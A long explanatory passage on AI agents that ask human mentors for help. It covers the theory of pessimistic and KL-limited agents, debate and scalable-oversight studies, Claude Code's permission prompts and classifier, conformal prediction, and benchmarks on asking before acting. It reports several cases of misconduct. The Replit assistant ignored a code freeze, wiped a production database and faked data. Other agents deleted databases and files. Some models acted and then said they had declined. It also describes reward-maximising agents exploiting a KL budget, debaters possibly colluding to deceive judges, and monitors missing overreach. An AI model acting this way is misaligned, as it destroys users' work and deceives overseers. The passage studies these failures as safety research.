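Cohen and Hutter know of only one stronger performance guarantee for environments this general, asymptotic optimality, and it requires destructive exploration. They therefore argue only informally that the pessimistic agent would significantly outperform some human mentors.

The paper starts with an agent that has no pessimism and plans for the single most probable world. It treats this agent as close to optimal, unlike people, so the agent should do better than people on most tasks. Unless performance drops suddenly as pessimism increases, a more pessimistic agent should still do somewhat better than people. With β = 0.99, the agent should roughly be able to act on any pattern that its observations make more than 99% certain, including patterns that people miss.

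The argument is plausible for β = 0.99, but the safety guarantee requires much more pessimism. In the earlier example, β had to be within one hundred-millionth of 1. The only patterns the agent could then count on using are those that are at least 99.999999% certain, and few new discoveries are that certain. Stronger protection against unprecedented events therefore leaves the agent less room to outperform its mentor.

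### Staying close to a model of the mentor

Another approach is to reward the agent for good results but limit how far its behaviour can differ from the mentor's. Developers train language models in roughly this way. They first train a model to predict human text and then reinforce responses that score well, with a penalty for differing from the original model.

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each sequence of actions has one probability under the agent and another under the original model. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over the agent's own behaviour and measured in nats. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the model does with a probability of *e*⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000.

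Requiring the agent to stay close to the mentor's true policy would rule out anything the mentor would never do, because even a small chance of such an action makes the divergence infinite. But developers have only a model of the mentor, which gives some probability to actions it has not learned to rule out. Suppose the mentor never sends the robot through the crowd, while the model gives this a probability of one in 1,000. The mentor's divergence from the model is only 0.001 nats. An agent that behaves exactly like the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the mentor.

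A stronger optimiser makes this worse, because it can search for high-reward actions that the model wrongly allows. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that an agent can exploit such errors for the rest of its life while using only a small, fixed KL budget. The theorem applies to an ideal Bayesian model of the mentor, which considers every computable policy and gives more prior weight to those with shorter programs.

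1. Choose an event that is simple to describe and has never happened, such as the start of the year 2030.
2. For every policy the mentor might be following, the model also considers a twin that behaves identically until the event and then maximises the agent's reward. The twin's program needs only Δ extra bits to describe the event, the reward and the switch.
3. Before the event, a policy and its twin make the same predictions, so no amount of data can tell them apart. Once the event happens, the model still gives a probability of at least 2 to the power −Δ to reward-maximising behaviour.
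4. The agent can therefore wait for the event and maximise reward from then on, with a total divergence of at most Δ bits. If Δ is 30, that is about 21 nats, however long the agent continues.

The pessimistic agent's protection also relies on twins, but that agent plans for the worst of them. In this case, an agent that seeks reward can turn a twin's small probability into a certainty.

More training data barely helps. It rules out events that have already happened, so the agent has to wait for a slightly more complex one. But the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

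The danger also depends on the assumptions that near-maximal reward requires something harmful, such as taking control of the reward signal, and that the agent is capable enough to work out how to do it. A weak agent with the same KL budget might never find the harmful policy.

Other ways of measuring distance can be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. If this distance is limited to 1%, an agent could take a fatal action with almost 1% probability even if the model were a perfect copy of a mentor who would never take it.

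### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and the agent wrote the teacher's. Another program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, or word fragments. The agent's total divergence from Mixtral over a conversation could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

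The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a neutral 0.5 each time. The agents spent much of their budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. They also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. The agents with 10 nats followed the same strategy less reliably.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." Staying within 10 nats of Mixtral therefore probably didn't keep the agent within 10 nats of human behaviour. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a separate language model, rated Mixtral's original conversations better than the 20-nat agents' in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agents' in 84.7%.

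With the same total budget, longer conversations have a smaller divergence per token. But silence was about as common in longer conversations as in shorter ones when the budget was 10 nats, and more common when it was 20, so developers should look at the total divergence. The experiment involved no catastrophe, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test their claim that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple.

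Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the agent's distance from the cautious imitator instead of from an ordinary model. As long as the true mentor is among the imitator's plausible models, the imitator never overestimates how likely the mentor is to take an action. An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the mentor. Sometimes no policy will be close enough to the imitator, so the agent must be able to ask for help instead of acting. They expect the resulting performance to be "decently-superhuman" but not the best possible.

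Even with a perfect model, there would still be a problem if the mentor can make mistakes. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can roughly match the best run the mentor would achieve in 22,000 attempts, but it could also make, every time, a mistake that the mentor makes once in 22,000 attempts. If the budget were the only protection, keeping the agent's risk of causing a particular disaster below 1% would require the mentor's own risk of causing it to be below about 10⁻⁴³⁷.

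### Actions the mentor has never taken

A more capable agent is valuable largely because it can find actions its mentor wouldn't have thought of. The agent can ask the mentor about each such action, give it up, or take it without protection.

Asking is not much use if the mentor only demonstrates. Suppose a medical agent works out that a new combination of drugs would cure a patient, but when it asks the doctor, the doctor prescribes the usual treatment. Kosoy's agent learns that the doctor doesn't use the combination and gives it up. Plaut and colleagues' agent has no stored case in which the doctor chose the combination, so it would always ask before using it and then follow the doctor's answer. A very pessimistic agent either avoids the combination or leaves the decision to the doctor. In all three cases the patient misses the cure. A less pessimistic agent, or one with a KL budget, might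 prescribe the combination, but no theorem guarantees that it won't kill the patient.

The query rate may also stop falling, because an agent that keeps having new ideas may never finish learning about its mentor. If it asks about a new idea on 1% of steps, it makes 10,000 queries in a million steps and 100,000 in ten million.

To approve a new action, the mentor has to judge it. This works well when checking a solution is much easier than finding one, as in Kosoy's combination lock. The doctor, however, would have to predict the effects of a treatment nobody has tried, and people often miss errors even in more familiar work.

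### Models that already outperform experts

On some tasks, AI models already do better than the experts who might supervise them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments in AI research. A model or a human expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, and the same coding agent ran the experiments in both cases. Each attempt at one of the eight open-ended tasks could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a chip for training AI models. The researchers recruited 24 experts with relevant research experience and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task.

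Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as this expert benchmark (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. Its attempts cost $282 on average, and the experts' cost $9,123. If an expert had to approve this model's experiments, the model's choice would often be better than the expert's own.

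The models were not better at everything. In the strongest human attempts that the researchers reviewed, the expert measured how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. When the researchers hid the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, this drop could be due to chance, and the scoring method had not been hidden from the experts.

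People may also still be better at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between two AI safety research proposals at a time and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, and human researchers scored an estimated 77%.

A mentor may therefore be more capable than the agent in some decisions and less capable in others, so the agent would ideally ask only when the mentor is likely to know better. The pessimistic agent's rule comes closest to this, because it compares the reward the mentor might get with the reward the agent can count on.

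A bad experiment in *TasteVal* wastes only computing time, and the score soon reveals the mistake, so the benchmark doesn't show whether either side would be better at avoiding a trap.

### Helping the mentor with AI

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find a flaw can still recognise it when the other, equally capable system points it out.

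Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how success depends on the gap in ability. Language models played four games in which a "guard" tries to see through or restrain an opponent. The researchers rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess. If the opponent's rating at a game is *D* points higher than the guard's, the guard wins with probability

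1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

A guard rated 400 points below its opponent at the game itself therefore wins one time in 11. But general ability doesn't help both roles equally, so the researchers estimated its effect on performance in each role separately. The table shows the resulting estimates for an opponent whose *general* rating is 400 points above the first guard's.

| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
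|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest rate, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The estimates already allow for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Such chains help in games that favour the guard, but every check has to succeed. If three checks each succeed independently 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time.

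The games are simple, and the researchers instructed the opponents to misbehave, so these figures are rough. Some details are more encouraging than the totals. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were better at producing flaws that worked, but those flaws were no harder to notice. In Wargames, guards improved with general ability, while their opponents mostly did not.

More recent studies have tested debate with human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Listening to a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for the wrong answer,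 didn't help. Weighted voting among several judges gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate was less reliable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Discussion among judges could also backfire. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, while the reverse was true in diverse panels.

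*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming problems and visual puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposes an answer and argues for it. A second copy, the critic, agrees or disagrees, and the judge then decides whether the answer is correct. The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

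| Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

A critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the results, since a critic helped when the gap was 8.5 percentage points but not when it was 13.2. A single critique was almost as useful as a longer debate.

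Other formats may suit weaker judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step and present a consensus. This beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges but did slightly worse with stronger ones. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses AI judges to provide the training signal for another model. Longer debates helped a deliberately weakened judge more than a normal one. With one extra rebuttal, the model trained with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge.

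### From average accuracy to the risk of a trap

These improvements are far too small to meet the requirements of the theorems. Suppose a panel misses 34.7% of fatal proposals, which is the overall error rate in the best result from Carro and colleagues. The panel then cuts the agent's risk to about a third. To have a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 proposals, the agent could propose a fatal action no more than about once in 345,000 times, instead of once in a million without a panel. If the agent proposed one once in 1,000 times, the panel would have to catch 99.9% of them.

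A judge's average error rate can be even less relevant when the agent searches for plans the judge will approve. Suppose a judge misses only 1% of fatal plans, and the agent considers 1,000 fatal plans that appear to offer high reward. The judge would approve about ten of them. If the agent has learned what the judge approves, it may propose one of those ten. Studies that test judges on a fixed set of questions don't measure this risk.

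One could treat a person and their AI assistants together as the mentor. This would help Kosoy's agent little unless the combined mentor never entered a trap, because the agent's regret bound hardly depends on the mentor's skill. The assistants are more valuable with a mentor-relative guarantee, because the agent inherits any improvement in its mentor.

Engels and colleagues also consider how failures add up over time. If each check fails with probability *p*, and any failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of keeping control falls by half after ln(½)/ln(1 − *p*) checks. With one check a day and a 1% failure rate, that takes 69 days. Extending it to ten years would require a failure rate of about one in 5,300. For comparison, they cite US limits of one in 100,000 per hour for fatal aircraft accidents and one in 10,000 per year for damage to a nuclear reactor's core.

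Assistance could come closer to such rates when the mentor can check a claimed flaw exactly. In the programming problems used by Elasky and colleagues, the critic can name an input on which the program fails, and the judge only has to work through that input. Such a check would keep the agent out of a trap only if the critic knew about the trap and pointed it out. Two copies of the same model might both overlook it, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

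## Language-model agents that ask people before acting

A language model can act as an agent by making tool calls, which are requests for ordinary software to take actions such as running a command, deleting a file or sending a payment. Anthropic has published a lot of data on one such agent, Claude Code, which writes and runs software. Until August 2026, its default was to show the user each command or file change and wait for approval. Each prompt is a query with the user as mentor, but the theorems' assumptions about the mentor mostly don't hold for these users.

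An agent that asked only before irreversible actions would rarely interrupt anyone. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify about a million tool calls by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the agent would ask about once every 125 calls. Not all of these calls are traps, since most emails do no lasting damage. But the agent would have to recognise the dangerous ones, and the person would have to give the right answer.

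### Judging instead of demonstrating

In the theorems, the mentor chooses the action. A Claude Code user who sees a permission prompt instead judges an action the agent has already chosen, so the user has to recognise a trap, not just avoid choosing one.

Other questions are closer to requests for demonstration. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason, at 35%, was to let the user choose between several approaches. Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval for an action. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A user who picks from a list can still choose only the options the agent thought of, so the safe option has to be among them.

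Experienced users approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work, and argues that oversight requires only that people can intervene when it matters.

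This works well for mistakes that unfold slowly or that someone can repair, but it offers little protection against a trap. Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that an agent running in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds.

### A mentor who stops reading

Plaut and colleagues also assume a mentor with a fixed policy, but people who face a long series of prompts change how they answer.

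According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. This suggests that they read plans more closely, although plans may also need correcting more often.

Anthropic tested users' attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so people may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also published the study to justify a change to its product.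 Still, the decline is hard to reconcile with testers following a fixed policy.

Here, unlike in the theorems, extra queries make the mentor's later answers worse, so an agent that asks about everything may be less safe than one that asks only about the few actions that matter. Asking less often would not be enough by itself, because even early in a session the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

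Cohen's agents can in principle handle a mentor who changes, because they let the mentor's policy depend on the whole history. But a tired mentor approves almost everything, so an accurate model of that mentor will predict approval for almost any action.

### A program in the mentor's place

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by having a second language model, called the classifier, handle most approvals. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans have started in this "auto mode" by default. The classifier checks potentially harmful tool calls and blocks those it classifies as too dangerous. Claude Code then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

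The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study, or 89%. The testers rejected only six of the commands that it let through, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the total to 943. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that auto mode would still have allowed 11% of the commands. To have a 99% chance of making 10,000 tool calls without running a fatal command, an agent with this protection could propose one at most once in about 110,000 calls. With the testers' catch rate, the limit would be once in 860,000.

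The classifier did worse on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. To keep the agent's explanations from leading the classifier to a bad decision, Anthropic shows it only the user's messages and the tool calls.

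These misses are relevant to another assumption, that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's. Nobody has such a class for the users of a coding agent. The classifier instead works from written instructions, including more than 20 default rules about what to block and a description of the systems the user trusts. General rules can describe what is dangerous, but they can't determine what a particular user would allow. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

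### Commands that look alike

Plaut and colleagues' familiarity check needs a usable measure of how similar two situations are. Comparing the wording of commands is a poor measure, because the same command may delete either a test database or the production database, which holds a business's live data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("Database destroyed. I am to blame"), reported that Claude Opus 5 had confused the two databases.

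Anthropic gives a similar example, adapted from its log of internal incidents. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared cluster of computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job might have belonged to someone else.

Sometimes the agent can't see the difference. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, asked agents to do things such as cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation when one or two reservations matched that name. Cancelling was irreversible. They varied what the search showed and counted how often the agent went ahead. They tested 36 earlier models and three of the newest available in October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

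| Matching records | What the agent can see | Earlier models that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | Only the first record | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | The first record; the tool's description says that it returns only one | 84% | 38–81% |
| Two | The first record, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | The first record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
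| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |

The earlier models often ignored a count of two, even though most could report it correctly when asked. The newest models always opened the second record and then never acted. This large improvement depends on the search giving some sign that a second record exists.

Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent could do better without such a sign. If every lookup returns the same results in both worlds, the agent is equally likely in each to act before asking its first question. It can ask every time or never, but it can't ask only when there are two reservations. The same problem arises in Heaven or Hell, but here a designer can change what the agent sees.

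In a customer-service test, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the first. When the search returned the second customer first, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers then made the search require the customer's street and return only accounts that matched it. For truthful users who knew their street, the agents completed almost as many tasks as they had without the second customer.

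### Answers that don't last

The agents in the theorems learn from the mentor's answers, but a deployed language model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) do not change when a user answers. The answer stays in the conversation's text, where it can influence later actions, but a new conversation starts without it unless the product saves it.

Claude Code users can save an answer as a permission rule, but many of these rules are far broader than the original question. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many had allowed every Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules so that they can't bypass the classifier. Plaut and colleagues' agent would learn from one approval only that the action is acceptable in nearly identical situations.

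An answer may also fail to influence the agent within a single conversation. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using an AI coding assistant made by Replit. According to the OECD incident record *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), the assistant disregarded Lemkin's explicit order to leave the code alone, wiped the business's production database, and then made up data to hide the mistake. In a post reproduced by The Stack, Lemkin said this had happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

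The agent didn't act on what the mentor had told it. The mentor had given the right answer in advance, so neither the mentor's competence nor the number of queries was the problem. The theorems assume that the agent acts on the mentor's answers, because doing so is part of the algorithm. A language model receives instructions as part of its input, and nothing guarantees that it will follow them.

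The assistant then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually. The OECD record describes the loss as permanent. If Fortune is right, the deletion wasn't a trap in the strict sense. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve rollback and add a mode in which the assistant can only plan. Separating the databases protects the production data even when the assistant disobeys.

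### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction comes closest to providing a formal guarantee for language models that ask for help. This statistical method turns a model's confidence scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used it in their system, KnowNo, to decide when a robot should consult a person.

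1. The robot receives an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave". A language model writes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability of being right.
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability reaches a certain threshold. These options form the answer set.
4. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the set to a person, who picks the right option or stops the robot.

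The threshold comes from a set of calibration cases in which someone has already labelled the right option. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave the right option. Suppose there are 400 cases and the user wants the robot to succeed at least 85% of the time. The basic method sorts the 400 scores and takes the 341st lowest. If that score is 0.8, the answer set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives a plastic bowl 0.55 and a metal bowl 0.35, the set contains both, so the robot asks.

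The number 341 comes from a ranking argument. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 341/401 chance, just over 85%, of being among the lowest 341. Whenever it is, the right option is in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though a worse model produces larger sets and more questions.

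Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the particular calibration set they collected. If the person always answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step, the robot fails only when the right option is missing from its set of options.

In a task with several steps, the robot's actions affect what it sees next, so the steps are not independent cases. KnowNo therefore treats each whole task as one case and scores it by the lowest probability that the model gave to the right option at any step. In a test where a real robot arm sorted toy food, the target success rate was 75%. The robot completed 74% of 50 tasks, compared with 38% without help, but it asked at least one question in 92% of them.

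For traps, the main weakness is that the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose one instruction in 100 involves a metal bowl that would start a fire in the microwave. A robot could microwave the bowl every time and still meet a 99% guarantee.

Very low failure rates also require many calibration cases. Guaranteeing a 99.9% success rate takes at least 999 cases, and guaranteeing at most one failure in a million takes at least 999,999. With fewer cases, the robot can't use the ranking argument to exclude any option, so it always asks. Labelling 400 single-step cases took about an hour and a half, and at that speed a million would take about 3,750 hours.

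Unlike the agents in the theorems, KnowNo doesn't learn from the answers it gets. Its threshold stays the same, so if the mix of cases doesn't change, the number of queries grows linearly with the number of tasks.

The new cases must also resemble the calibration cases, and the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes this requirement too. In a kitchen full of unfamiliar appliances, the model may be confidently wrong far more often, and the new case is then no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. The difference between cases can also be subtle. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that calibrating a model on its own answers gives no valid guarantee once the model reads other agents' answers to the same question, because it tends to conform to them.

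Several newer methods address parts of these problems. *CORA* (2026) limits the rate of harmful actions by agents that operate phones to a level set by the user. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets separate limits for different parts of a tool call, such as the recipient, account or password, because an average over the whole call can hide rare errors in the part that matters most. If conditions change after calibration, it reports only how often the agent stayed within the limits and claims no guarantee.

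*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) goes further and controls the running error rate at every moment, even for a model that keeps learning. In tests on a medical model, the error rate never crossed the chosen limit in 20 repetitions at three different limits. The method would suit an agent that learns from its mentor. But a limit on the error rate still allows some errors, and one may destroy the agent or the data.

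### Do agents know when to ask?

Most deployed agents use no such method and rely on the model's own judgment. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this judgment on 300 programming and database tasks. They removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each task, and most gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. The agent could ask a simulated person, who answered every relevant question correctly. The table shows how often each model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

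| Model | Database tasks: full information | Database tasks: has to ask | Programming: full information | Programming: has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

On programming tasks, no model asked about more than 36.2% of the gaps. The GPT models rarely detected a gap and instead worked from wrong assumptions. Claude detected gaps more often but didn't always act on them. In 45% of its failures to follow the user's intent, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

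Developers can train models to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues gave a smaller model a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming, and vice versa. Here the answers do change the model's weights, but only during training.

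A wrong guess in these tasks does no lasting damage, but *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes actions that do. It has 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, such as a contradiction in the instructions, so that the agent should carry out one and either decline the other or ask about it. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right.

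The models were no more careful when their actions had consequences. They correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something, such as deleting a file, and on 61.8% of tasks that only involved providing information. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. In 2.6% of the runs where a model should have held back, it took the action or delivered the result and then said it had declined. Asking a question after acting would be too late to avoid a trap, and the user might not learn of the mistake.

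All the models in these two benchmarks have newer versions. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at completing tasks but worse at holding back. The Sophia Silva experiment shows further progress, at least when the danger is visible in the search results.

Models still have trouble with unfamiliar kinds of irreversibility. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, invented worlds in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Anything it has read stays true, so reading the wrong record makes the necessary change impossible. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the much older GPT-4o-mini read that record in a quarter to three quarters of episodes. DeepSeek Flash rarely did.

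All of these models except GPT-4o-mini planned perfectly when reading was harmless, so the task itself wasn't too hard for them. A one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of their mistakes, and repeating it on every record prevented most of them. Zhang concludes that the models can work out what is irreversible but do so reliably only when something prompts them at each step. People can write such reminders only for traps they have anticipated.

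### Backups and sandboxes

On a computer, people can remove many traps instead of teaching agents to avoid them. A backup lets someone restore deleted data, and a sandbox keeps the agent's mistakes from affecting anything outside it. Both make ordinary trial and error safe, so the mentor's competence matters much less. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without a check because the user can review the changes and reverse them with version control.

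*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. A backup can't recall a confidential email that someone has read, and cancelling a payment doesn't help if the recipient has already spent the money.

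Even an ordinary file can be hard to restore. In one experiment, someone else edited a file after the agent did. Restoring the whole file from a backup undid the agent's change but also erased the other person's work. A program that merged the versions saved both when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

Backups also fail in practice. In the case Antipov described, they saved only part of the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, erasing months of work. A backup protects against an agent only if it is complete, recent and out of the agent's reach.

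A different weakness of sandboxes is that many useful tasks require access to the outside world. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but laborious to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. The boundary can also be less clear than it looks. The junctions in the headline of SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* are links that make a folder stored in one place appear inside another. A program that follows such a link while deleting one folder can delete files somewhere else.

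Making an action reversible can also make agents less careful. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of the earlier models a tool for undoing a cancellation, models that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve of the 13 acted when the search showed one record but reported a count of two. Eleven of those 12 told the user about the second record in at most half of the runs in which they acted, which makes the undo tool less useful because users may not know there is something to undo.

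Waghmare and Sufi also estimated how many prompts backups could replace. They took 1,209 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on harmless tasks and calculated how often a program would have stopped the model to ask for approval. The program would have asked before any action it couldn't classify as fully reversible, for a total of 1,904 prompts, or about 1.6 per run. Automatically copying private files before the agent added to them would have removed only one of these prompts, because few of the recorded actions were file changes of this kind. Backups would replace many more prompts for a coding agent, which spends much of its time editing files, than for one that handles bookings, messages and payments.
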